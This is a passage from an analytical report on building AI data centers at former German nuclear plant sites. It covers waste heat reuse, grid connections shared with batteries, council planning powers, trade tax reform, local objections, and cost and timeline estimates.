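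According to the German Energy Agency (dena, 2026), the economics ministry began consulting on a draft of the bill in April, while the government was still discussing the rules for data centers. The cabinet approved its version on 24 June, and the Bundestag held the first reading overnight on 24–25 September. Burtscher expected the Bundestag to pass a much weaker act in November. The 2023 rules apply until an amendment takes effect.

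Industry and environmental groups disagreed about the bill before a committee hearing in October (Oder, 2026). Bernhard Rohleder, who runs Bitkom, welcomed it as a partial correction of impractical rules but complained that the ministries had made the efficiency limits worse while trying to improve them (Bitkom, 2026). AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automation, warned in April that the planned changes would raise energy consumption in data centers and in industry generally, and take Germany further from its savings and climate targets (AlgorithmWatch, 2026). Critics also object to exemptions from the waste heat rule. The research institute Fraunhofer ISI estimates that these exemptions would waste 80 TWh of heat by 2045, worth 5.8 billion euros, or about 73 euros per MWh (as cited in Jendrischik, 2026). The loss is real where a buyer is near enough to take the heat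 for less than this, but at a remote site, delivering the heat could cost more than it is worth.

### A test in the Rhineland

The best German evidence on large data centers outside cities comes from the lignite mining area west of Cologne. *Abwärmenutzung aus Rechenzentren im Rheinischen Revier* (2026), by North Rhine-Westphalia's energy and climate agency, NRW.Energy4Climate, examines 11 possible sites with a combined capacity of just under 2 GW. Microsoft has announced investments at three of them.

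The study assumes liquid-cooled computers that give off heat at 60 degrees. That is warm for a data center, but most heat networks need 80 to 120 degrees, so a heat pump has to raise the temperature. Most of the sites also need a pipeline of 20 km or more. Even with generous subsidies, heat from a 150 MW data center with such a pipeline would cost 92 euros per MWh, including 24 euros for the pipeline. Heat from large heat pumps that draw on outside air or a river would cost 82 to 85 euros per MWh, and deep geothermal heat only 53 euros.

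Distance matters less when the customer is large. The study found that waste heat can compete with the alternatives over these distances:

| Heat delivered per year | Roughly equivalent to | Competitive up to |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GWh | 500 apartment buildings | 4 km |
| 100 GWh | 1,000 apartment buildings | 7 km |
| 500 GWh | 5,000 apartment buildings | 20 km |

Even with Cologne and Düsseldorf nearby, the region would have trouble reaching 20 percent reuse. If the nearest data centers supplied the existing heat networks in and around the two cities, the networks would use 11.4 percent of the available heat. A 90 km pipeline system linking eight data centers would raise this to 14.1 percent, but the heat would cost 39 percent more, and the investment before subsidies would double to 1.6 billion euros. Reuse is limited by the number of nearby customers, who can take far less heat than the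 data centers produce.

### Who could use the heat near the old plants

A 300 MW AI factory would have to reuse about 470 GWh a year to reach a 20 percent reuse share. NRW.Energy4Climate's comparison with Cologne implies a heat demand of about 8 MWh per inhabitant, so 470 GWh would heat a town of about 60,000 people. The table lists the nearest sizeable town to each site and its approximate straight-line distance.

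| Site | Town | Distance | Inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stade | Stade | 4 km | 48,000 |
| Grafenrheinfeld | Schweinfurt | 8 km | 54,000 |
| Grohnde | Hameln | 9 km | 58,000 |
| Isar | Landshut | 13 km | 75,000 |
| Brokdorf | Itzehoe | 14 km | 32,000 |
| Unterweser | Bremerhaven, across the Weser | 14 km | 118,000 |
| Würgassen | Höxter | 15 km | 28,000 |

All seven towns are within the 20 km that the study considers competitive for large deliveries, but most are too small to take so much heat. Schweinfurt or Hameln would have to connect almost every building to a heat network and supply it from the data center alone. The study assumes that waste heat covers only half of a network's needs, because demand is low in summer and very high on cold days. A town would therefore need about 120,000 people and a heat network in every street to take the data center's heat. Only Bremerhaven comes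 close, and its existing network already gets heat from a waste incinerator, as do those in Hameln and Schweinfurt.

A 100 MW data center would be easier to place. It would have to reuse about 160 GWh of heat, enough for 20,000 people, and could probably deliver it competitively over 8 or 9 km. Grafenrheinfeld, Grohnde and Stade would be plausible sites if the town receiving the heat has or builds a large enough network. New networks gain customers slowly, and the study found that their heat is very expensive in the early years.

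The operator could instead look for customers nearby. Fish farms, insect farms and some food producers need heat below 50 degrees all year round, so they could use the waste heat without a heat pump. The study found that supplying them was competitive even over several kilometers, but its largest case was 200 GWh a year, and a 300 MW AI factory would need more than two customers of that size. Heavy industry is a less obvious buyer because industrial processes generally require 100 to 200 degrees, and companies with hotter processes often have waste heat of their own. The chemical plants at Stade, for example, need steam.

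The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the state governments, wants the amended act to explicitly recognize direct deliveries to neighboring businesses, and mentions rural areas as a reason. This would help at the old nuclear sites, where such businesses could settle on spare land nearby. According to the government's strategy, some places with enough grid capacity lack a suitable heat network, and the waste heat rules should take this into account, so some exemption for remote sites is likely.

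An exemption from the waste heat rule would remove one obstacle to an AI factory at Brokdorf or Würgassen, but most of the heat would go unused. Planners put nuclear plants away from large cities for safety reasons, so a data center that reuses one of these sites is also away from large cities' heat networks. A developer on a greenfield site can look for land beside such a network.

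## Who else wants the sites, and who decides

Large batteries are the main competing use for the land and grid connections at former nuclear plants, but a battery and a data center can often share a site. The town council is a bigger obstacle, because a data center usually needs a local plan that only the council can adopt.

### What owners are doing with closed plants

EnBW has gone furthest at Philippsburg on the Rhine, where it is dismantling two reactors. EnBW says it has made the final investment decision for a battery there that can deliver 400 MW and store 800 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough to run at full power for two hours. The company planned to start building in early summer 2026 and finish by the end of 2027. It expects to pay for the battery through electricity sales and grid services, without subsidies. Next door, the grid operator TransnetBW has built a converter station for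 Ultranet, a direct-current line that will bring wind power from northern Germany.

The plan for Biblis in Hesse is more speculative. World Nuclear News reports that a laser fusion power plant is supposed to open there by 2035. Its lasers would heat and compress tiny fuel capsules until atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. Nobody has generated electricity this way yet, so the date is very ambitious. A project like this can keep land from being used for anything else for years, whether or not it succeeds.

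Before PreussenElektra discussed data centers with Nvidia, it had proposed a battery at Brokdorf of up to 800 MW and 1,600 MWh, twice the size of the one at Philippsburg. It planned a first stage of 100 MW for 2026. The company's October statement, as World Nuclear News reports it, does not mention the battery, so it is unclear whether the plan still stands.

At Würgassen, the federal storage company BGZ wanted to build a logistics center that would sort radioactive waste for the Konrad repository. The federal environment ministry dropped the project in December 2023, after years of local opposition. The decision removed a large competing use for the land, but the opposition showed that people who have lived beside a nuclear plant for decades do not always accept new projects there.

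| Site | Owner of the plant | Other use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippsburg | EnBW | 400 MW battery | Investment decision made |
| Neckarwestheim | EnBW | Battery and solar park, besides a data center | Planned |
| Biblis | RWE | Laser fusion plant | Planned for 2035 |
| Brokdorf | PreussenElektra | Battery of up to 800 MW | Unclear |
| Würgassen | PreussenElektra | Logistics center for radioactive waste | Dropped in 2023 |

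### Competition for land

A battery the size of the one at Philippsburg needs perhaps 5 to 10 hectares, about a third of the land a 300 MW data center needs. A large site could hold both once dismantling is finished. Until then, they would compete for the few plots the dismantling crews do not need.

Neckarwestheim shows how an owner can divide up a site. EnBW's nuclear subsidiary compared 14 possible layouts for the data center there, according to *Flächennutzungsplan 2. Änderung der 2. Fortschreibung* (2025), a planning document by vVG Lauffen, the association of three municipalities that includes Neckarwestheim. The turbine halls were too small, because the project needs at least two hectares in one piece. Larger plots around the halls would have interfered with the dismantling. The cooling tower's plot would not be free until about 2030, which was too late.

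EnBW chose unbuilt land for the data center, at the edge of an old quarry next to the plant. It had once set this land aside for a third reactor. EnBW now wants to put a battery where the cooling tower stands (Bubenheimer 2026, *Batteriespeicher statt AKW-Kühlturm*), so the two projects do not compete for land. The data center reuses the site only in a loose sense, because woodland has grown on most of its plot.

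### When a battery and a data center can share a connection

Competition for the grid connection is harder to avoid. Like a data center, a battery needs withdrawal capacity, in its case to charge. The connection can't serve both projects if each requires the right to draw its full power at any time and their combined demand exceeds the connection's capacity.

A data center and a battery can share a grid connection if the battery limits its charging to the capacity the data center leaves free. The table shows a hypothetical site with 400 MW of withdrawal capacity and enough feed-in capacity, a data center that draws a constant 300 MW, and a battery like Philippsburg's. The figures exclude energy losses.

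| Situation | Data center | Battery | Flow at the connection | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charges at full power | Draws 300 MW | Draws 400 MW | 700 MW inward: not allowed | – |
| Battery charges slowly | Draws 300 MW | Draws 100 MW | 400 MW inward | 8 hours |
| The grid can deliver nothing | Draws 300 MW | Supplies 300 MW | None | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Electricity is expensive | Draws 300 MW | Supplies 400 MW | 100 MW outward | 2 hours |

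Sharing costs the battery's owner money. A battery earns much of its income by charging when electricity is cheapest, which is often only a few hours around midday, when solar output is high. At 100 MW, the battery would take eight hours to fill, so it often couldn't charge fully in that time. If it also has to keep energy in reserve for the data center, the owner can trade less. The data center company would have to compensate the owner or own the battery itself.

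A battery would be easier to combine with a data center whose demand varies, because it could discharge when the computers draw the most power and recharge when they draw less. AI training runs almost constantly, so at an AI factory the battery would mainly help when the grid is short of capacity.

PreussenElektra would have to decide what a grid connection is for before applying for it, because it could not later transfer capacity reserved for a battery to a data center.

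### Why the council has a veto

German municipalities control land use through two kinds of plan. The land-use plan (Flächennutzungsplan) sets out roughly how the municipality intends to use all its land. The council adopts the local development plan (Bebauungsplan) as a binding bylaw that sets what an owner may build on each plot, how high and how densely.

Without a development plan, an owner can build inside a built-up area if the project fits its surroundings. Outside built-up areas, where most nuclear plants stand, the Federal Building Code allows little except "privileged" projects, which include farms, wind turbines and nuclear facilities. A nuclear plant could therefore be built there without a development plan, but a data center is not privileged. If the old plant had no suitable plan, the developer of an AI factory would need one, even on land that has been industrial for fifty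 years.

Batteries have an advantage here because, since the end of 2025, the code has also privileged large batteries close to a substation or a current or former power plant, if they stay within area limits. The owner of a closed nuclear plant could therefore get a permit for a moderately large battery there without asking the council for a plan. This could tempt PreussenElektra to build batteries first.

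Nobody can force a council to adopt a development plan. A council that agrees to one often chooses a plan tied to a single project, where the developer pays for the planning and commits by contract to build within a set time. Neckarwestheim is using this kind of plan. Its council approved a preliminary draft on 23 July 2025, according to vVG Lauffen's *2. Änderung der 2. Fortschreibung des Flächennutzungsplans* (2025).

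The plan also has to fit the plans of higher authorities. At Neckarwestheim, the land-use plan showed the site as farmland, so the municipal association has to amend it at the same time. About 2.9 of the 3.8 hectares lie in a green corridor that the regional plan protects from building. The planners argue that the corridor will keep its function because they will replant trees and hide the data center behind an earth wall. They also need permission to clear the woodland, where surveyors found sand lizards and endangered birds. The public and the authorities can comment twice before the council's final decision.

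The councils for PreussenElektra's sites are those of Beverungen (Würgassen), Stade, Stadland (Unterweser), Essenbach (Isar), Grafenrheinfeld, Emmerthal (Grohnde) and Brokdorf. Brokdorf has only about a thousand inhabitants, so a village council could decide whether a project worth billions goes ahead. In Bavaria, residents of Essenbach or Grafenrheinfeld could also petition for a binding local vote.

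### What the federal government proposes

Investors complain that permit procedures are long and complicated and differ from place to place, according to the German government's data center strategy. The government wants to review the rules, including those for emergency generators, with operators and spread good practice among the authorities. It also promises a guide to help municipalities choose suitable land. The council would still have the right to refuse a plan.

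Another government proposal could help PreussenElektra more directly. The government wants to designate preferred areas for data centers, where special rules would apply, and gives former power plants as an example. But the land should be ready for use, with no foreseeable competition for things like the grid connection. A half-dismantled plant whose owner also wants a battery might not meet either condition. Würgassen's released outdoor area looks like a better candidate.

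### Who gets the tax

Host towns have had little financial reason to welcome a data center. Companies with several locations pay trade tax (Gewerbesteuer) to each municipality in proportion to the wages they pay there. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2024), noted that data centers use a lot of land and energy but employ relatively few people. Most of the tax can therefore go to the town with the head office.

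The government wants to divide only 10 percent of the tax base by wages and 90 percent by the data centers' electrical connection capacity, not counting backup connections. For example, an operator might make a taxable profit of 100 million euros and have its only data center in a village that accounts for 10 percent of its wages, with its other employees at its head office in a city. The tax base would be 3.5 percent of the profit, or 3.5 million euros, and the village would apply a typical local rate of 380 percent to its share.

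| | Village's share of the tax base | Tax for the village |
|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 10% | 1.3 million euros |
| Proposed rule | 1% for wages + 90% for capacity = 91% | 12.1 million euros |

For a village the size of Brokdorf, 12.1 million euros a year would be about 12,000 euros per inhabitant, before other levels of government take their share. The village would get much less if the operator had other large data centers, and nothing if the operator made no taxable profit, which is a real possibility in the early years while it writes off its expensive chips. But a separate company located only in the village could already owe all its trade tax there, as long as it did not belong to a larger group for tax purposes.

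The Deutscher Städte- und Gemeindebund and the Deutscher Landkreistag (2026), which represent towns and counties, had suggested a special rule themselves and welcomed the proposed split. Bitkom (2026) also supports a larger share for host towns, but objects that the draft measures capacity by the maximum power in the grid contract, regardless of how much of it the data center already uses. A half-built data center with a 300 MW contract could draw tax revenue away from a town where the same operator runs a full one.

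The cabinet adopted the reform on 2 September, but it is not yet in force. Three months later, at a conference in Potsdam, the Christian Democrat Thomas Jarzombek was still promising host towns a larger share of the taxes from data centers, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen* (2026) reports that the aim is to make residents more willing to accept new data centers.

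### What residents may object to

The seven councils don't have a specific project to approve or reject yet, and World Nuclear News doesn't quote any mayors or residents. The dispute at Neckarwestheim gives a better idea of what to expect.

In July, Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Ärger in Neckarwestheim* (2026) described the town as divided over a data center that would use as much energy as a town, and included a photomontage of how large residents imagine it will be. *Geplantes Rechenzentrum der EnBW in Neckarwestheim bewegt weiter die Gemüter* (Bubenheimer, 2026) reports that EnBW spent three and a half hours explaining its projects in September. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Kraftwerksareal in Neckarwestheim* (2026) quotes a speaker in its headline as saying, "There will be discussions." By November, supporters and opponents had gone on a trip together to see what such a facility could look like,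 and Stuttgarter Nachrichten reported doubts that the data center would replace the millions the town used to receive from the nuclear plant.

The doubts are reasonable, at least about jobs. A nuclear plant employed several hundred people while it was running, and dismantling it keeps many of them employed for years. A 300 MW data center would probably need one or two hundred permanent staff. Construction would employ far more, but only for a few years, and many of the specialists would come from elsewhere.

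Noise depends on the size of the data center and its distance from the nearest houses. At Neckarwestheim, engineers assumed that all the equipment would run at full load day and night. They estimated that noise at the worst-affected homes would still be at least 8 decibels below the strictest German night limit of 35 decibels, according to vVG Lauffen. The estimate is preliminary and assumes quiet equipment and an earth wall 10 meters high. The engineers had not yet examined short peaks or low-frequency hum.

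A large AI factory would have a smaller noise margin. Eight decibels correspond to about six times the sound power, so a facility six times as large, with the same equipment at the same distance, would use up the whole margin. A 300 MW data center might cover four to eight times the area planned at Neckarwestheim. The fans needed for dry cooling would make the noise limit harder to meet. The developer could use slower fans, build higher walls or choose a plot farther from homes.

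Opinion polls show more support for data centers than the dispute at Neckarwestheim suggests. In a telephone survey of 1,006 people for Bitkom's *Trotz Kritik am Energieverbrauch* (2026), 66 percent said they would have a positive view of a new data center where they live, and 25 percent a negative one. Yet 88 percent thought that data centers use too much energy. Bitkom represents the industry, and the question did not specify the data center's size or location. Respondents who answered positively may feel differently about one that needs more electricity than all the homes in their county.

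Former nuclear towns may be more open to data centers than most towns, since they are used to large industrial buildings and have lost a major taxpayer. But residents of Neckarwestheim, which has the same history, still disagree. PreussenElektra would be wise to talk to a town's council before choosing a site there. Doing so could also strengthen its application for a grid connection.

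## Whether reuse saves money and time

Reusing a former nuclear site would probably save only one or two percent of the cost of an AI data center, because most of the money goes to chips and other computing equipment, which cost the same everywhere. Opening earlier would be worth much more than that saving. But reuse lets a data center open earlier only if the grid connection is delaying the project, and a former nuclear site also requires steps that a greenfield site doesn't.

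### What an AI data center costs

On the day PreussenElektra announced its review, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Berlin that a one-gigawatt AI factory costs about $50 billion (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product*). Most other estimates are lower.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers with satellite images and building permits, gives a typical data center cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The investment research firm Bernstein estimated $35 billion, compared with the $50–60 billion that Nvidia had given investors, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn expects a data center with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, including about 3,557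 racks (cabinets full of computers) at $9.1 million each, as reported in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Computing equipment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | $35 billion | 58% | 42% |
| Epoch AI | $44 billion | 68% | 32% |
| Foxconn | up to $47 billion | 69% | 31% |
| Nvidia | $50–60 billion | – | – |

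The totals differ partly because the estimates cover different generations of chips, and partly because a gigawatt can refer to the power of the servers alone or to all the power a data center draws from the grid. Epoch AI counts only the servers. Cooling and other equipment also need electricity, so its estimated cost per gigawatt drawn from the grid is closer to $30 billion.

Judging a site requires a breakdown of the costs other than computing equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) gives one for a US data center with an earlier generation of Nvidia racks: 12 percent of the total cost is for electrical systems, 8 percent for cooling, 5 percent for the building and 3 percent for land. That leaves about 72 percent for the computing equipment.

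At a PreussenElektra site, the developer would almost certainly have to build new halls and install new cooling. It would also need the same switchgear, backup power and cabling inside the halls as anywhere else. Only the land and the grid connection could be much cheaper, and they make up a few percent of the total cost.

### The saving on a 100 MW data center

A 100 MW data center might cost about 4 billion euros, based roughly on the price per megawatt that Epoch AI and Foxconn give. The table applies the US percentages to this sum. Of the electrical cost, an assumed 60 million euros goes on the grid connection, including the connection charge, the line and the developer's own substation. In this example, reuse halves the cost of both the land and the connection.

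| Item | Cost in million euros | Share | Saving in million euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 2,880 | 72% | 0 |
| Electrical systems inside the site | 420 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Cooling | 320 | 8% | 0 |
| Building | 200 | 5% | 0 |
| Land | 120 | 3% | 60 |
| Grid connection | 60 | 1.5% | 30 |
| Total | 4,000 | 100% | 90 |

The developer would save 90 million euros, or 2.25 percent. The savings would cover roughly ten or eleven months of the data center's electricity, and a price increase of about 3 percent for the computing equipment would cancel them out.

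Even this estimate probably overstates the savings, because land near PreussenElektra's rural sites should cost much less than land in the main US data center markets. If the data center needed 10 hectares at 150 euros per square meter, the land would cost 15 million euros. Halving the land and connection costs would save less than 40 million euros, about 1 percent of the total.

The saving might go mainly to PreussenElektra rather than the developer, because PreussenElektra can charge more for a plot with a good grid connection. The rent or purchase price could rise until the site costs a developer nearly as much as the next best one.

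These sums largely undermine the claim in the headline of Udinmwen's report that Nvidia aims to save billions. At a saving of 90 million euros per 100 MW, developers would save two billion euros only by building more than 2,200 MW on the old sites, more than the government's 2030 target for AI capacity in all of Germany. Nvidia itself would save nothing unless it paid for the data centers.

Over the life of a data center, the site matters even less, because the owner replaces the computers every few years but buys the land only once. Epoch AI converts all purchases for a modeled 1 GW data center in the United States into yearly costs, including the cost of capital. It counts 24 percent of the price of the servers each year, but only 13 percent of the price of the facilities. The total is $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or about 770 million euros for 100 MW. At 13 percent, the 90 million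 euros saved on the site come to 12 million euros a year, about 1.5 percent of this total.

How long the chips last affects the cost far more than the saving from reusing the site. According to Epoch AI, the 1 GW data center would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Scaled to 100 MW, the difference is about 550 million euros a year, some 45 times that saving.

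A comparison of two countries also suggests that location has a limited effect on a data center's total cost. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, estimates that a hypothetical 100 MW data center would have a similar total cost in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, although individual costs differ. GovAI calls the estimates provisional, and its model leaves out how long a large data center has to wait for a grid connection. A shorter wait might be the main advantage of building at a former power plant.

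### Which steps reuse would shorten

The next table compares two hypothetical data center projects of several hundred megawatts each, one on a greenfield site and one on spare land at a former nuclear plant. Each entry gives the month in which a step ends, counted from the start of the project. Many steps overlap.

| Step | Greenfield site | Former nuclear site | Effect of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
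| Secure the land | Month 9 | Month 3 | Shorter, with a single owner |
| Get an offer from the grid operator | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |
| Release the land from nuclear supervision | – | Month 27 | Added |
| Agree on distances and access with BGZ, which runs the waste halls | – | Month 27 | Added where waste is in storage |
| Get a local development plan and permits | Month 33 | Month 27 | Starts earlier, takes as long |
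| Put up the buildings | Month 57 | Month 51 | Starts earlier, takes as long |
| Receive the transformers | Month 66 | Month 66 | None |
| Get a substation bay and build the line | Month 78 | Month 42 | Much shorter |
| **Power available** | **Month 78** | **Month 66** | **One year earlier** |

The months are assumptions, but they fit the German evidence. Four years for transformers is the midpoint of the three to five years that Westnetz's Michael Stangel gave. Five years for a greenfield connection is between Orrön's offers, under which power would be available from 2030, and the International Energy Agency's figure of up to seven years.

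Two years may be slow for constructing the buildings. Developers of the US data centers in Epoch AI's database needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. xAI projected 12 months for its Colossus 2 data center. Construction is therefore unlikely to delay a German project.

In the example, reuse cuts three years from the work on the bay and the line, but the data center gets power only one year earlier because it still has to wait for its transformers. Shortening a step brings the date forward only while that step is the slowest.

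A developer could improve on this by ordering the transformers a year earlier, before the grid operator makes an offer. The transformers would then arrive in month 54, and the former nuclear site would have power two years before the greenfield site. The developer would risk owning expensive transformers without a grid connection, although reserving them early also earns points in the maturity procedure.

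Reuse would save only three months if releasing the land took four years instead of two, because the buildings would not be ready until month 75. Such a delay is realistic, since RWE's cleared land at Biblis was still under nuclear supervision nearly three years after the cooling towers came down. Würgassen's outdoor area avoids this risk because it has already been released.

Undeveloped land beside a substation with a free bay would also take about two years to connect. A project there and one at a former nuclear site would then both wait for their transformers until month 66. If the long-distance lines beyond the substation were full, both would have to wait for the grid operator to strengthen them.

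PwC's argument that closed plants shorten the time to power is therefore right only if the old site has a usable bay, spare capacity on the lines and land that is nearly free, and the developer has no equally well-connected greenfield site to choose from.

### Why 14 days applies only to a prepared site

Nvidia's 14-day projection for DSX POD, the AI factory design it presented at the Berlin event, covers only what happens after all the steps in the table. Nvidia's partners are to build the systems in containers and test them in a factory, which moves slow, specialized work away from the building site. According to Kerravala, each pod contains seven racks, about 20 km of copper cable between the chips and another 17 km of network connections.

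After the containers arrive, workers still have to connect them to the site's power, cooling and network, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days* (2026). The 14-day figure is a projection, because Nvidia expects its partners to deliver the first systems in early 2027, and EconoTimes notes that no operating facility has yet achieved it.

Nvidia's figure of six months for a conventional installation is plausible. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation. If DSX POD works as promised, it would save about five and a half months on greenfield and former nuclear sites alike.

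Delivering and connecting all the pods for a large AI factory would presumably also take longer than 14 days. Foxconn counts 3,557 racks per gigawatt, so a pod of seven racks needs about 2 MW, and a 300 MW data center would need around 150 pods. The first pods could start work while others were still on the way.

Kerravala thinks DSX POD will suit projects of several hundred megawatts whose operators already have a site and power but lack the time for a full construction project. A former power plant with a working connection for a large consumer could fit this description, but at Brokdorf and Grohnde, PreussenElektra would first have to obtain the right to draw that much electricity from the grid. Containers could still be useful at such sites later, because they would fit onto smaller plots around the dismantling work more easily than one large hall.

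### What opening two years earlier is worth

Huang said in Berlin that a 1 GW AI factory should earn about $40 billion a year, so opening three months late would lose about $10 billion. By the same method, opening a 100 MW data center two years earlier would be worth $8 billion, nearly twice the cost of building it.

That figure is far too high because Huang counted revenue, not profit. The owner of an unopened data center has no income, but also has no electricity bill or staff to pay and, most importantly, may not have bought any chips yet. Huang also has a commercial interest in the argument, since customers who worry about delay may order sooner.

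*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious method. It values each hour a GPU sits idle during construction at $2.40, the market rent for an H100, an older Nvidia chip. In its model, 100,000 H100s need a facility of about 131 MW, so a 100 MW facility would hold about 76,000. Renting those for two years would cost $3.2 billion.

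The method fits a company that already owns chips but lacks the electricity to run them better than it fits a developer on a former nuclear site. It would not make sense to buy chips in 2027 for a data center that gets its electricity in 2032. A developer who orders the chips to arrive when the site is ready loses only the profit it would have made in the meantime.

That profit can be estimated as revenue minus running costs and the yearly cost of the equipment and buildings. An earlier version of Epoch AI's model, for H100 systems, gives a cost of $10.8 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. A 100 MW facility in Newkirk and colleagues' model has about 81 MW of it, so the facility would cost nearly $0.9 billion a year. The table assumes that customers rent every chip around the clock. The three prices are the researchers' main figure and the lowest and highest they tested.

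| Rent per GPU-hour | Income over two years | Costs over two years | Value of opening two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1.3 billion | $1.7 billion | –$0.4 billion |
| $2.40 | $3.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $4.00 | $5.3 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.6 billion |

At the middle price, opening two years earlier is worth about $1.5 billion, which is less than a fifth of the figure from Huang's method but around 15 times the saving on land and grid connection. Opening seven weeks earlier would earn the developer as much as that saving, and a delay of the same length, for example because workers found unexpected contamination, would cancel it out.

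The result depends heavily on demand. The data center breaks even at about $1.31 per GPU-hour, and below that price, opening earlier would only bring losses sooner. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, yearly profit would fall by almost three quarters if a third of the chips had no customer. PreussenElektra and Nvidia haven't named a customer, so nobody can yet say which row of the table applies.

The table leaves out a benefit of waiting. Chips improve quickly, so a developer who opens two years later can buy better ones for the same money, which makes up for part of the lost profit. An AI company that fears falling behind its competitors would value opening two years sooner more highly, since its loss from waiting could be larger than the market rent.

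Newkirk and colleagues found that in the United States, how soon a data center gets power can matter more than the price of its electricity. They compared power plants on the data center's own land with a grid connection, which they assumed would take 2.5 to 5 years. Solar panels with batteries were rarely the cheapest source of electricity, but they took only two years to build. When the researchers included the cost of chips sitting idle while waiting for power, a direct-current version of this system was the cheapest option in 85 percent of locations.

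The finding supports the idea that a fast connection is valuable, though probably less valuable than the 85 percent suggests. That figure depends on treating the chips as idle from the start, and the researchers took their waiting times from power plants joining the grid, not from large consumers. A developer also could not easily copy the solar solution in Germany. The cost of such a system depends mainly on the longest cloudy spell it has to cover. A foggy site in northern California was nearly three times as expensive as a Colorado site with about the same annual sunshine, and German winters are darker than those at either site.

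### What other German projects show

Several projects in Germany already reuse industrial sites or buildings. In the table, the power in Munich is a rough estimate for 10,000 GPUs.

| Project | Former use | Power | Cost | Dates | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz Digits, Lübbenau | Coal plant | 200 MW | 11 billion euros | Construction began in November 2025; first phase due at the end of 2027 | Under construction |
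| Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia, Munich | Data center | About 20 MW | 1 billion euros | Opened in early 2026 | Operating |
| EnBW, Neckarwestheim | Unbuilt land beside a nuclear plant | – | – | Preliminary draft of the local plan in July 2025 | Planning |
| Uniper, more than ten sites | Mainly coal and gas plants | – | – | – | Three projects well advanced |

Lübbenau, in Brandenburg, is the best German example of a large AI data center at a former power plant. The project there by Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl and Kaufland, shows that a company will commit billions to such a site. The planned two years from the start of construction to the first phase match the assumption in the schedule above.

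The Lübbenau project costs 55 million euros per megawatt, more than the 40 million assumed in the 100 MW example, so it doesn't show that reuse is cheap. The higher cost doesn't prove that the site made the project more expensive either, because Schwarz may have chosen newer chips or included later replacements in its budget. Measuring the site's effect would require knowing what Schwarz would have paid for the same data center on undeveloped land.

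The coal plant at Lübbenau also closed in the 1990s, and its land never needed release from nuclear supervision. Old coal plants can have polluted soil, but they have no adjacent spent fuel halls. Among PreussenElektra's sites, Würgassen is the closest match to Lübbenau, having closed at about the same time.

The same limits apply to Uniper, whose sites mostly held coal and gas plants. Uniper has more experience than PreussenElektra in marketing old sites to data center operators, but its projects are still plans. RWE owns closed nuclear plants as well as coal sites. Its best-known projects for the nuclear land are the fusion plant at Biblis and the waste treatment at Gundremmingen.

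Deutsche Telekom's AI factory in Munich is the fastest of these projects. Langkamp reported in *AI Turbo for Gigafactories* that the company promised in its first announcement to launch by 2026 at the latest. The company says it went from idea to launch in six months.

Telekom could move so quickly because it modernized an existing data center, which already had a building and an electricity supply. The Munich project therefore supports the idea behind Nvidia's 14 days, that computers can be installed quickly when everything else is ready. It is not evidence about a site where the developer still needs a local plan, a new hall and a grid connection. A statement published by Deutsche Telekom (2025) described the project as one of Germany's largest GPU deployments, but it is small compared with a 300 MW AI factory, which would use about 15 times as much power.

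On these rough figures, using an existing building did little to reduce the cost per megawatt. One billion euros for about 20 MW is around 50 million euros per megawatt, close to the figure for Lübbenau, where Schwarz is building new halls. This would make sense if chips make up most of the cost.

Neckarwestheim is the only one of the four beside a nuclear plant. According to osna.fm's *EnBW Eyes Former Nuclear Site for AI Data Center*, EnBW's chief executive, Georg Stamatelopoulos, proposed it for an AI data center under the European Union's program to expand computing power, and praised its strong grid connection and fiber-optic links. The EU wants "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. By Foxconn's count, that many chips in Vera Rubin systems would need almost 400 MW, which is probably far too much for the 3.8 hectares in the local plan.

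EnBW's progress suggests that reusing a nuclear site may not save time. Even on unbuilt land outside the dismantling area, the local plan is taking years, as it would on a greenfield site.

### Examples abroad

Widows Creek in Alabama has one of the few finished data centers on the site of a large closed power plant. Google announced it in 2015, the year the coal plant there shut down, and cited the existing power lines as an advantage. Construction did not begin until 2018, though Google may not have needed the capacity sooner. The data center is now operating.

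No closed commercial nuclear plant appears to have a large AI data center on its land yet. Trawsfynydd in Wales, where the reactors stopped in 1991, is sometimes suggested as a candidate, but it has no finished data center either. Its case shows that a site can be closed for decades without attracting a large new user.

The most advanced examples of nuclear site reuse are on US government land. According to a presentation published by the National Academies, the Department of Energy chose four sites for AI data centers and new power plants in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. All four have been used for nuclear research, weapons work or uranium enrichment.

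At Paducah, the department invited offers in November 2025 for up to 700 acres (about 280 hectares), roughly ten times what a 300 MW data center needs. Offers were due by the end of January 2026, and the agreement with NextEra and its partners followed in July. If the campus opens in 2031 as expected, about six years will have passed since the department chose the site. That is no faster than the hypothetical schedule for a German nuclear site, although the Paducah campus is much larger and needs its own power supply.

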